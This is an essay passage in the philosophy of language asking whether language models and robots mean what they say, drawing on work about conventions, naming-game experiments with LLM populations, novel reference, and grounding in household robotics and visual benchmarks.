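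Pronouns allow even more readings. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them, which makes four readings. Most people picture Maya in her own glasses, but those who know that Sita can't see far without hers may picture Sita. If a model wrote these sentences without intending any of the four readings, there would be no fact about which was correct.

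The meaning of "There is something in the boot" depends on which English the speaker is using, since a boot can be part of a car in Britain but is footwear in Canada. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue more generally that any set of marks could belong to infinitely many languages, so a speaker has to pick out one set of conventions. That takes beliefs about what the words mean, a wish to express something, and beliefs about how others will interpret it. These attitudes can be *implicit*, showing in behaviour even if the speaker couldn't put them into words. Suppose Sita uses a word that can name an animal or a piece of equipment. She has a separate concept for each, and her intention consists in which concept leads her to speak.

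These examples are good evidence that intentions select among the meanings a convention allows. They are weaker evidence about "Most dogs live ten to thirteen years", which has far fewer possible meanings to select from. The pair also point out that Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car when she is talking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand. The local convention rules out that meaning even if she intends it.

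Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit attitudes. Tokens often aren't meaningful units. The same kind of program can train on proteins or brain scans, and its input doesn't identify tokens as pieces of words. And the token "bat" gets the same vector whichever meaning the writer intended. But this last point is true only of the token's initial vector, before later layers separate the two meanings, as they tend to do with "kiwi". If an implicit intention is an internal state that corresponds to one meaning of a word and explains the speaker's use of it, then a state that separates the two meanings of "bat" and affects what the model writes next comes fairly close. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that such a state isn't about bats, but that is a claim about what gives internal states their content, which facts about tokens don't settle.

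### Doing without intentions

If a word's history were enough to fix what it refers to, models wouldn't need intentions to refer to things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to defer to other users, and that deferring to English speakers in general wouldn't settle which bat is in the window. They also criticise the idea that a model's use of a name refers to whoever is the main source of its information under that name. On that view, if most of the training text containing "Muhammad" is about a famous boxer, a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to a theory based only on the training data. But a bank's chatbot would get the name from the customer's file, as the bank's computer got "Samuel" from a form, and a theory that traces each use of a name separately would pick out the right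 man.

Conceptual roles also seem not to require intentions. According to one theory, anyone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of them from "A and B", means *and*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical AND gate follows the same pattern, so the pattern amounts to *and* only if A and B are claims that can be true or false. The objection seems right, but it counts against models only if their other sentences aren't claims. If "dogs bark" in a chatbot's reply is already a claim about dogs, "and" can join it to another claim.

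Anyone who holds that a chatbot's text is meaningless still has to explain how people learn things from it. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies that a bat can. The reader in effect pretends that a competent English speaker wrote the reply, and takes "bat" to mean the animal because the reply would otherwise be irrelevant and false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result *ersatz meaning*. A reader who thought of cricket bats would have guessed badly, but strictly speaking wouldn't have misunderstood anything.

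That is hard to accept, and it doesn't explain why the pretence works so well. Readers could also pretend that an English speaker had made an ant's trail, but they would hardly ever learn anything from it. They learn from chatbots because training has tied the chatbots' sentences to the way English speakers use theirs.

The pair accept that a photocopy of a book keeps its meaning, since the copier preserves what the author wrote. They deny that a model preserves meaning, because it would have ended up with the same parameters if its training text had come from people whose language had the same grammar and statistics as English but different meanings. The parameters would be the same, but the people on Putnam's two planets also talked in the same way, and their word "water" still referred to different liquids.

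### A code from balls in urns

Two machines can develop a code without having beliefs about each other. In *Signals* (2010), Brian Skyrms describes a way of learning simple enough to carry out with balls and urns. Suppose that machines replace the sexton and Revere. The sexton's machine has an urn for "land" and an urn for "sea", each containing one ball marked "one" and one marked "two". Revere's has an urn for one lantern and an urn for two, each containing a ball marked "land" and a ball marked "shore". Each machine draws a ball from the urn for what it has just detected, does what the ball says and puts it back. If the defence matches the attack, each machine adds another ball of the kind it drew. Here are three possible rounds:

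| Round | Attack | Sexton's machine | Revere's machine | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Land | Draws "one" | Draws "land" | A "one" goes into the land urn and a "land" into the one-lantern urn |
| 2 | Sea | Draws "one" | Draws "land" | Nothing, because the defence failed |
| 3 | Sea | Draws "two" | Draws "shore" | A "two" goes into the sea urn and a "shore" into the two-lantern urn |

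At the start, the defence had a 1/2 chance of matching the attack. After round 3, every urn contains two balls that fit "one if by land, two if by sea" and one that doesn't. The defence will succeed if both machines draw a ball that fits or if neither does, so the chance is ⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓ = 5/9. If each urn had gained ten balls that fit and no others, the chance would be (11/12)² + (1/12)², or about 85 per cent. Which code develops depends on luck in the early rounds. If the machines had drawn "two" and "land" in the first round, they would have started towards the opposite code. Mathematicians have proved that with two equally likely attacks, this process leads to one of the two perfect codes with probability 1.

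If the British are equally likely to come by land, river or sea, and there are three signals, the machines can get stuck with an imperfect code. The sexton's machine might show one lantern for both land and river, and sometimes two and sometimes three for the sea. Revere's machine then always gets the sea right but has to guess between land and river, so it succeeds two-thirds of the time. Neither machine can do better by changing its behaviour alone, although a perfect code would succeed every time. A code may also fail to develop if one attack is much more common. If the British come by land 90 per cent of the time, always defending the land route succeeds that often without any signals.

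Groups can also settle on a shared word when their members interact only in pairs. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes simulated agents that each keep a list of words for an object. When two agents meet, one says a word from its list. If the other has that word too, both delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it. Eventually the whole group has the same word, as groups of robots did in earlier experiments. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015) reports that people playing a similar game also settled on a shared name, although nobody could see what the whole group was doing.

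The urns don't meet Lewis's definition of a convention, because they have no expectations or preferences. They fit Ruth Millikan's looser definition much better, since each machine repeats a pattern because of precedent.

### Machines that agree on names

Neural networks can also develop codes through reward. In 2016, Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni had two networks play a referential game. One network received two photographs and was told which was the target. It sent a symbol to the other, which received the same photographs and had to choose the target. Both earned a reward if it chose correctly. The symbols meant nothing at first, but the networks learned to use them successfully. Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni later found that networks in this game could also communicate about images of random noise, and that the features they relied on didn't correspond to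 the kinds of object in the photographs. So a researcher who translated a symbol as "dog" because it usually accompanied photographs of dogs could easily be wrong about the networks' code.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In most of their experiments, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters. Both copies gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each prompt listed the copy's last five meetings, and the order of the letters changed every time.

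With each of the four models tested, groups settled on a single letter, and with three of the models they did so within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 also agreed on a letter, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

Some letters won more often than others, even in groups whose members had no initial preference. In a game with only Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on their first turn, which isn't reliably different from half. After a match they nearly always repeated their letter, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched to their partner's. On the third turn, after two failures to match, copies that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. This difference spread through the group until M usually won.

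The researchers also added copies that always chose the losing letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established choice. In one Llama 3 group, a single copy out of 48 (2 per cent) was enough, while one Llama 2 group switched only when 67 per cent of its members were committed to the other letter. In an experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg object that the models may have been reproducing what they had learned about such experiments. They described the game to 14 models and asked about it. Most identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice that had worked, and many predicted that everyone would end up making the same choice. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery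 and colleagues answer that this knowledge doesn't determine which letter a player should choose. If every copy had stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would have stuck to different letters and the group would never have agreed. Committed minorities also couldn't have replaced the winning letter.

The reply is convincing about the choice of letter, but where the players learned to coordinate doesn't matter much for a theory of convention. Barrie and Törnberg mention that people who have studied economics also coordinate better.

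A more serious objection is that copies of a model may agree because they share a preference, not because they adapt to one another. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with 12 small models, and ten of them formed conventions. But with five of the fastest, the first twenty pairs all matched, always on the first name in the list. These copies agreed from the start, so they couldn't have been adapting to one another, and agreement of that kind isn't a convention. When Bin Tareaf gave each copy the names in a different order, the same five models took between 75 and 129 meetings to agree, and still settled on the same name. Simple agents following Baronchelli's rules typically needed about 2,000. So the copies did adapt to one another, but a shared preference helped them agree much sooner.

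### Lewis's conditions, one at a time

*Conformity* sometimes requires only behaviour. The copies conform when they all choose M, and a chatbot conforms to English usage when it calls dogs "dogs". But conforming to Lewis's convention of truthfulness and trust requires a mind, because it involves trying to speak truly and believing what others say. Post-training that rewards true answers produces behaviour that looks like trying to speak truly.

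*Expecting others to conform* is the mental condition that language models come closest to meeting, since they are built to predict what people will write. The copies in the naming game also chose as if they expected their next partner to behave like the last. But when Flint Ashery and colleagues described the game to several models and asked whether they were facing one player or a whole population, they always answered one player. This may not disqualify them, because Lewis allowed that people's knowledge of their conventions can be unspoken and limited to particular cases. It might therefore be enough for a model to expect each partner in turn to conform, provided that it has an actual expectation and not just a number that functions as one.

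*Preferring to conform* is harder to establish. The prompt told each copy to maximise its points, which doesn't show that it wanted any. Behavioural experiments can test one part of the condition, which is whether a player would switch if the others did. Lewis would have changed sides of the road if the other drivers had, and the experiments with committed minorities show that many copies likewise change their letter when enough others do. But Bin Tareaf also ran a version that rewarded players for choosing *different* names, and reports that this didn't reverse the tendency to form conventions. Players who matched in order to win points should have stopped, so the points don't seem to have been the reason for matching, at least in these small models, though leading chatbots might do better.

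The condition that *another regularity would have served as well* doesn't require a mind. It seems easy to meet, because any letter earns the same points, and it doesn't require that a group be equally likely to settle on each letter. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) uses models' choice probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes choosing between two words. Above a threshold that ranged from two copies to about 10,000, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That could still be a convention if a group that started with the other word would have kept it.

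In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) worked out how large a committed minority it would take to make a very large group switch from one word to another. For one pair of words, copies of a DeepSeek model needed a minority of 21 per cent to switch in one direction and 29 per cent in the other, so each word was stable once everyone used it, as Lewis's condition requires. For another pair, the group abandoned the first word without any committed members, while no committed minority or even majority could make it abandon the second. If nobody would stick to the first word even when everyone else was using it, it isn't a real alternative, and using the second looks more like a shared habit than a convention.

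*Common knowledge* is the most mentally demanding condition, because each member has to know what the others know. The copies in these experiments couldn't have had it, since their prompts never mentioned a group. If a researcher told them about the group, they could write that everyone knew the rules and knew that the others knew, but this wouldn't settle whether they knew it. People may not always meet this condition either, as Tyler Burge's isolated speakers suggest.

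The groups whose members adapt to one another and could have settled on a different word have conventions in the looser sense, which also covers Skyrms's machines. Their members would need beliefs and desires to have conventions in Lewis's sense.

### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald think that the names models invent are some evidence that models have beliefs and desires. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and state true facts under that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text, because nobody there had called him Marion Starlight. They call this the *novel reference problem*. The problem is even clearer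 when a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names the parts, since the parts didn't exist before.

On the standard view, introducing a name takes an intention to refer to something with it. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places where people might supply the intention instead:

- *Post-training.* They expect that models without post-training could also do the task well enough.
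- *The developers.* Two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
- *The user.* The same prompt could come from a program that generates prompts at random, with no user intending anything.
- *The reader.* If a reader's interpretation were enough, a sentence that the wind had blown into the sand would mean as much as one that someone had written there. A more careful version, which counts only interpretations that give the reader knowledge, would still give linguistic meaning to a frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before wet days.

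The problem disappears if models have intentions. According to *interpretationism*, a view associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by whether it makes accurate predictions that cover a wide range of situations and are easy to work out. "The apple fell because it wanted to be on the ground" fails, because we have no independent way to tell when an apple will want that. "She bought a coffee because she wanted one" does much better, since it also predicts that she won't want another after drinking several.

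A chatbot that has read that Lu is a professor of French history will probably write that Lu teaches students and reads French. We can easily predict this by supposing that the chatbot believes Lu is a professor, but we could not hope to calculate it from billions of parameters. Interpretationists can therefore conclude that the chatbot has the belief, without claiming that it is conscious or especially intelligent.

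Such an explanation should predict how the model would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. The facts above fit Saint-Just and Couthon as well as Robespierre, because all three sat on the Committee and died together. If GPT-4 intended Robespierre, it should say that Marion Starlight was born in Arras. A researcher could run the conversation many times from the same point and ask for the birthplace. If the answer was always Arras, the intention would explain the model's behaviour well. If it was sometimes Decize, where Saint-Just was born, the model hadn't settled on anyone when it made up the name. By the same standard, a desire for points is a poor explanation of Bin Tareaf's small models, which kept matching when matching lost them points.

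On the interpretationist view, experiments can address the question about models' attitudes. The view's main weakness is that it is based only on behaviour. Ned Block's Blockhead would behave just like someone with beliefs, and its stored list of replies would be far too long for anyone to use to predict what it will say. Interpretationists would apparently have to say that it has beliefs, and many people reject the view for that reason. They still face the novel reference problem, unless they deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone.

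### Who answers for the sentence?

Speakers correct one another and hold one another to what they have said. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that chatbots take part in the first practice but not the second. For example, a user asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Eiffel Tower, and explains that the question was about Paris, Texas. The chatbot apologises and describes the town in Texas. Leighton calls this ability to adjust when corrected *norm-sensitivity*. *Norm-responsibility* would require the chatbot to treat its statements as its own commitments, defend them, and accept blame when they turn out to be false, and Leighton thinks current models do none of this. A chatbot that names Sydney as the capital of Australia and accepts the correction to Canberra may say Sydney again in the next conversation.

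Forgetting a correction doesn't show that the original statement meant nothing. A man with severe amnesia may say Sydney every morning and be wrong each time. Small children also mean things before anyone holds them responsible for what they say. Leighton gives the example of a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want", and also uses it to argue that speaking doesn't require the elaborate intentions Grice described. Responsibility seems to matter more for asserting something, which includes vouching for it, than for using words meaningfully.

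A machine can be corrected against the facts even when nobody can hold it responsible, as a legal case shows. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea discusses a lawyer named Lee, whose brief cited *Matter of Bourguignon*, a decision that a chatbot had made up. The court could tell that the citation was false without asking what the chatbot had intended, because lawyers' conventions for citing cases determine what would have made it true. A system that had to find each decision in a legal database before citing it could have caught the mistake.

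But the court could discipline only Lee. A lawyer who is trying to be truthful, as Lewis's convention requires, looks up the decision before citing it.

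## What limits on machine understanding follow?

Some of the claimed limits on machines disappear once the machine has the right information. A legal database, for example, would have given Lee's chatbot what it needed. Other limits also apply to people, and a few have nothing to do with information.

*Gaps in the data* are facts that a system couldn't have learned from what it received. Photographs of a cupboard don't show which mugs the family drinks from. *Missing context* affects any listener, however well trained. Nobody can tell from the words "Pass me that" whether the speaker wants the salt or the bread, so there is a limit to how much of a speaker's meaning a listener can recover from words alone. *Denials in principle* are arguments that a machine wouldn't understand even if it never made a mistake, and Searle's is the best known.

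| Claimed limit | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap in the data** | Two households with different customs produce the same data | A system with only those data gets the custom right more often than guessing would |
| **Missing context** | People who know the language well also have to guess | Someone reliably recovers the meaning from the words alone |
| **Denial in principle** | An argument that understanding requires something besides performance | A flaw in that argument, or a better theory of understanding that machines satisfy |

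Gaps and missing context lead to errors, so experiments can test for them, but the claim that machines can't, in principle, understand doesn't predict any errors. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that consciousness depends on the physical organisation of living, metabolising things and not on computation. Like Searle, they think that giving a robot a camera adds no understanding. How closely a robot's behaviour resembled a person's wouldn't be evidence for or against this view.

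A brain also receives only signals from the eyes, so the argument depends on metabolism making the difference. Whether it does is a question for biology and philosophy. Bishop and Nasuto leave open whether people could build a conscious machine with the right physical organisation.

### What a household robot has to find out

Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *EgoAsk* that a robot told to "put my cup back" may recognise every cup on the table and still not know which one is the speaker's or where it goes. More photographs of other people's kitchens wouldn't help much, because they don't show who owns this cup.

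Their system fills the gap by asking the user questions. The user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. When the user picks up a cup, a program works out what information the robot would need about it for later chores, checks what the robot already has on record, and asks about one missing fact. In a simulated home, 18 people compared this with answering questions after the task and with deciding for themselves what to teach. Eleven liked the questions during the task best, though some found them disruptive. The study measured how much work the teaching was for people, not how well the robot did its chores afterwards.

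Robots can get the same kind of information in other ways. According to *PARAssist* (2026), a robot can learn people's preferences from what they say, from what they demonstrate, or by watching them do their share of a joint task, such as making a pizza. The robot then has to remember whose preference it was, since two people in one house may want opposite things. The software in *CarryOn* (2026) keeps a separate record for each person and applies only the speaker's own facts.

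Conventions that begin after training also leave a gap, but it is often small. If a family starts calling one of its eight rooms "the den", identifying the room takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which a single remark supplies. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Large Language Models* that systems built on language models used to do nearly all of their learning in training, but now increasingly learn during use.

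### Having the information and acting on it

A robot can be told a household's preference and still fail to follow it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, used simulation to test six models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each instruction gave a task, such as putting a mug on the table, and a preference, such as turning the handle outward. When the preference concerned how to handle an object, the strongest model, π0.5, completed every task but scored only 25 per cent for satisfying the preference.

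The instruction stated the user's preference, so the robot had that information, but it hadn't learned to move differently in response. After training on demonstrations of all the kinds of preference studied, π0.5 scored 82 per cent in familiar layouts and 28 per cent in unfamiliar ones.

Most of that drop comes from unfinished tasks rather than a failure to carry a custom from one room to another. The robot gets credit for a preference only if it finishes the task, and it finished 37 per cent of tasks in the unfamiliar layouts. Dividing the preference score by the completion rate gives an average of about 76 per cent for satisfying the preference in finished tasks, compared with 97 per cent in familiar layouts. Preferences that affect which object to choose, such as using a coaster for someone who likes to protect the table, carried over less well, at about 61 per cent compared with 98 per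 cent in familiar layouts.

Li, Tang and colleagues also replaced some of the stated preferences with hints. For example, they told the robot that a mug had just come out of the microwave and was too hot to touch, instead of asking it to pick up the mug by its handle. A version of π0.5 trained on tasks with and without preferences scored 70 per cent on such instructions. So a robot can sometimes infer an unstated preference from a hint. But the researchers chose all the preferences in advance, picking ones that are easy to put into words and measure, and they didn't test on a real robot or in a real household.

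Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found that a robot model may ignore instructions if the arrangement of objects in its training scenes always showed which task to do. When they changed the instruction but not the objects, the model they had trained this way carried out the new instruction 0 per cent of the time. The same design succeeded 97 per cent of the time in a scene where only the instruction identified the task. Training one model on both kinds of scene didn't help, since it scored 98 per cent in the second kind and still 0 in the first. Another robot model, π0.5, followed the changed instructions 28 per cent of the time.

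In the training scenes where the layout L revealed the task T, the words W added no information about the task once the robot had seen the objects, so I(T; W | L) = 0. The training data contained plenty of instructions, but the robot didn't need them to identify the task in those scenes. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, but showing the same scene with different instructions might. Li, Tang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their robots learned preferences better when the demonstrations included the same layouts without any preference, and when the researchers spread a fixed number of demonstrations over more layouts.

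### Which end of the knife

Freestone holds that engineers have to supply a household's conventions or let the robot observe them. Handing someone a sharp tool is a good test, since it was one of Freestone's own examples. According to *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (2025), earlier grasping methods left part of the object free for a person to hold but didn't account for which part the person would want.

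*LLM-Handover* (Tulbure, Zurbrügg and colleagues, 2025) gave that decision to a language model. Given the tool's name and what the person wants to do with it, the model works out which part the person should hold, and the robot grips the tool somewhere else. With no training on the particular tasks, a physical robot succeeded 83 per cent of the time, and people preferred its handovers in 86 per cent of cases. Some tasks involved unusual uses, such as playing a xylophone with a screwdriver, similar to those in Freestone's survivalist challenge.

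A later system from the same laboratory gets its general knowledge from an image generator, which produces pictures of a hand using the tool in different ways (Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues, 2026, *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection*). The robot compares these pictures with a camera view of the person's hand and presents the tool to suit the closest match. Twelve people tried the system with five objects, including a hammer and a ladle. Ten thought it understood the task better than an earlier system did, and 2.67 times as many handovers needed no adjustment of the grip. The participants didn't rate it significantly higher for safety or comfort.

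No engineer had to write a rule for each tool, but this doesn't refute Freestone. The language model and the image generator learned from text and pictures made by people who use tools, so they had records of use. The results do show that a robot needn't observe each custom itself. It can get widespread customs from a model that somebody else trained, and use its camera to find out what a particular person is about to do. The xylophone example is also slight evidence that a model can work out a suitable handover without copying a custom, since few people have written about handing over a screwdriver for use on one.

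The handover system in *LLM-Handover* can still fail when its vision software mislabels the parts of an object. If the software labels a screwdriver's shaft as its handle, the language model may mix up the two ends even if its reasoning from the labels is sound.

### A proof about primes and a tray of mugs

Like Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic, a claim about models' limits on SimpleBench has become outdated. SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, designed to be easier for people than for models. Nine people averaged 83.7 per cent on it. The test's makers used to state on its web page that this was better than every model tested, including one that scored 81.9 per cent, but they have since crossed that out.

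Models have gone furthest where a program can check the answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent achievements a formalisation in Lean of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof by its form, so a model can use it to test its proofs without help from a person.

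A result like this shows how far inferential competence can go. It doesn't test referential competence, because a valid proof holds for any objects that satisfy its assumptions, whatever the symbols stand for. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but mathematicians still have to judge whether that statement expresses the hypothesis they had in mind.

*Humanity's First Exam* is a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. To target weaknesses, the researchers built groups of four similar questions from ones that at least one of five models had got wrong. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The average for these five fell to 86 per cent when a model had to be right consistently, over repeated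 tries and closely related questions. Small error rates add up quickly in this kind of scoring, because a system that is right 97 per cent of the time, with errors at random, gets four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols.

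### Weak vision or ungrounded words?

Critics who think that models' words aren't grounded could cite a model's failure to count the mugs that have no steam. The task requires applying "mug" and "steam" to things, which these critics say text can't teach. But a short-sighted person who knows what "steam" means might also miscount the mugs.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. If a model gets the picture of the mugs wrong, the researcher first replaces the picture with a written list giving each mug's position and whether it is steaming. If the model now counts correctly, it understood the question. Next, the researcher shows it two pictures that differ only in the steam over one mug and asks whether they are the same. If it can't tell them apart, the problem is in its vision. If it can tell them apart but describes both mugs as steaming, the problem is more likely to be in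 how it connects the word "steaming" with what it sees.

Existing tests don't separate these so neatly. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause. Perception accounts for 53 per cent, wrong conclusions about things the picture doesn't directly show for 41 per cent, and abstract reasoning for 5 per cent. The most common specific cause, at 21 per cent, was missing a decisive visual detail, which seems like weak vision. Mistaking an object, a person or a person's role came next at 20 per cent, and could be either. Some of these errors may also arise because text and image models organise fine details differently.

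The models' uneven results suggest that particular visual weaknesses explain much of their errors, since a general failure to connect words with things should have lowered the scores more evenly. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of 21 abilities but scored below a Chinese model, Qwen-3.8-Max, at perceiving colour. The best score for recognising text in images was 45.3 per cent.

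Models do better than people at some visual tasks. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6 per cent of the harder questions in *FlowBench* (2026) about which objects are near one another, compared with 71.3 per cent for people, though the model and the people answered different subsets. Although people obviously knew what "in front of" meant, they were right only 54 per cent of the time when a movement changed which objects were in front of which. In every error, they gave the answer that had been correct before the movement.

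Tasks that require looking over a picture repeatedly have been especially hard for models. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), three people averaged 96.1 per cent on 85 such problems, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 per cent. Developers have released stronger models since. The problems were tasks such as counting separate regions in an image, which someone can fail at while knowing what a region is.

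So the evidence supports a modest version of the critics' claim, that models apply words to things less reliably than they connect words with one another. It doesn't show that models can't do so at all, which is hard to believe of a system that answers 96 per cent of such an exam correctly.

### Grounding without a body

Some critics think better cameras wouldn't be enough, because meaning requires a body that acts. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that part of the meaning of words is emotional and bodily, and that text doesn't capture this part. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) accept that intelligence needs grounding but deny that it needs a body. They define grounding as a consistent, causal connection between symbols and something outside them, and embodiment as a presence in physical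 space.

They define intelligence as having four properties, and argue that a system without a body could have them all:

- *Motivation* requires ranking some states above others, and the ranking has to come from something outside the symbols.
- *Prediction* doesn't require grounding, as language models show.
- *Understanding causes* requires acting and finding out what happens, but the actions can be digital.
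- *Learning from experience* requires a way to tell better results from worse ones and a way to improve, and programs that learn chess by playing have both.

One example is a language model that works on the internet, writes its own software tools and keeps notes in files. A person asks it to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It might sell fixes for other people's code, compare what it earns from each kind of work, and do more of whatever pays best. The person helps with things like identity checks but contributes no ideas.

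In this plausible example, the thing outside the symbols is money. The model can't change a bank balance just by writing a different number in its notes, but the balance is a fact only because people treat it as one. If this agent is grounded, it is grounded partly by a human convention. It is less clear that the agent is independent of bodies, since it relies on a person's body whenever it needs that person to pass a check. Ma and Narayanan also admit that other definitions of intelligence could lead to other conclusions.

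A month earlier, Harnad (2025) had defended the opposite view in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, in response to a different paper. He thinks a learner has to acquire some categories directly, by trial and error with the things themselves, finding out which features matter for doing "the right thing with the right kind of thing". This requires movement as well as senses. A learner may need to learn as few as 1,000 words this way and can get the rest from definitions. A language model hasn't learned even those first words directly, so Harnad says it is "cheating" with text written by people who have.

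Harnad's requirement is reasonable for "horse" but less so for "file" or "invoice". An agent that sends invoices and finds out which ones get paid is learning by trial and error to do the right thing with them. *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) suggests that meaning is grounded less in the body than in the relation between an agent and the environment it works in. On that view, the internet agent could have grounded some of its words but not others. Harnad thinks a language model has grounded none of its words, but he accepts that it can still be useful because its definitions can teach new words to a person who already has the basic ones.

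### Why skill doesn't settle the matter

If a robot learned a family's customs so well that it never again brought anyone tea in the ornamental mug, that would be excellent evidence that it has the information and uses it. It wouldn't show whether the robot's internal state for that mug has original content, because according to theories of content, that depends on other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière say it depends on why training selected the state. Others say it depends on what people use the robot for, or deny that anything without a metabolism could have states that matter to it. Two robots could bring the right mug every time and differ in all these respects.

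Doubts about original content don't imply that a robot will make mistakes. A pocket calculator gives 8 for 3 + 5 whether or not the numerals mean anything to it. A critic who predicts failure must also claim that some task requires original content. Bender and Koller made such a claim about arithmetic, so better models could refute it. Searle made no such claim, so better models don't affect the strength of his 1980 argument.

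A theory of content can still help to predict which mistakes a system will make, for example by drawing attention to states that track raters' opinions. But an engineer can use such facts about training without deciding whether they give a state content. Someone deciding whether a robot may hand out kitchen knives needs to know how often it offers the blade instead of the handle, including in unfamiliar kitchens and poor light. Being certain that the robot's states mean something to it, or that they mean nothing, should not change how many accidents that person expects.
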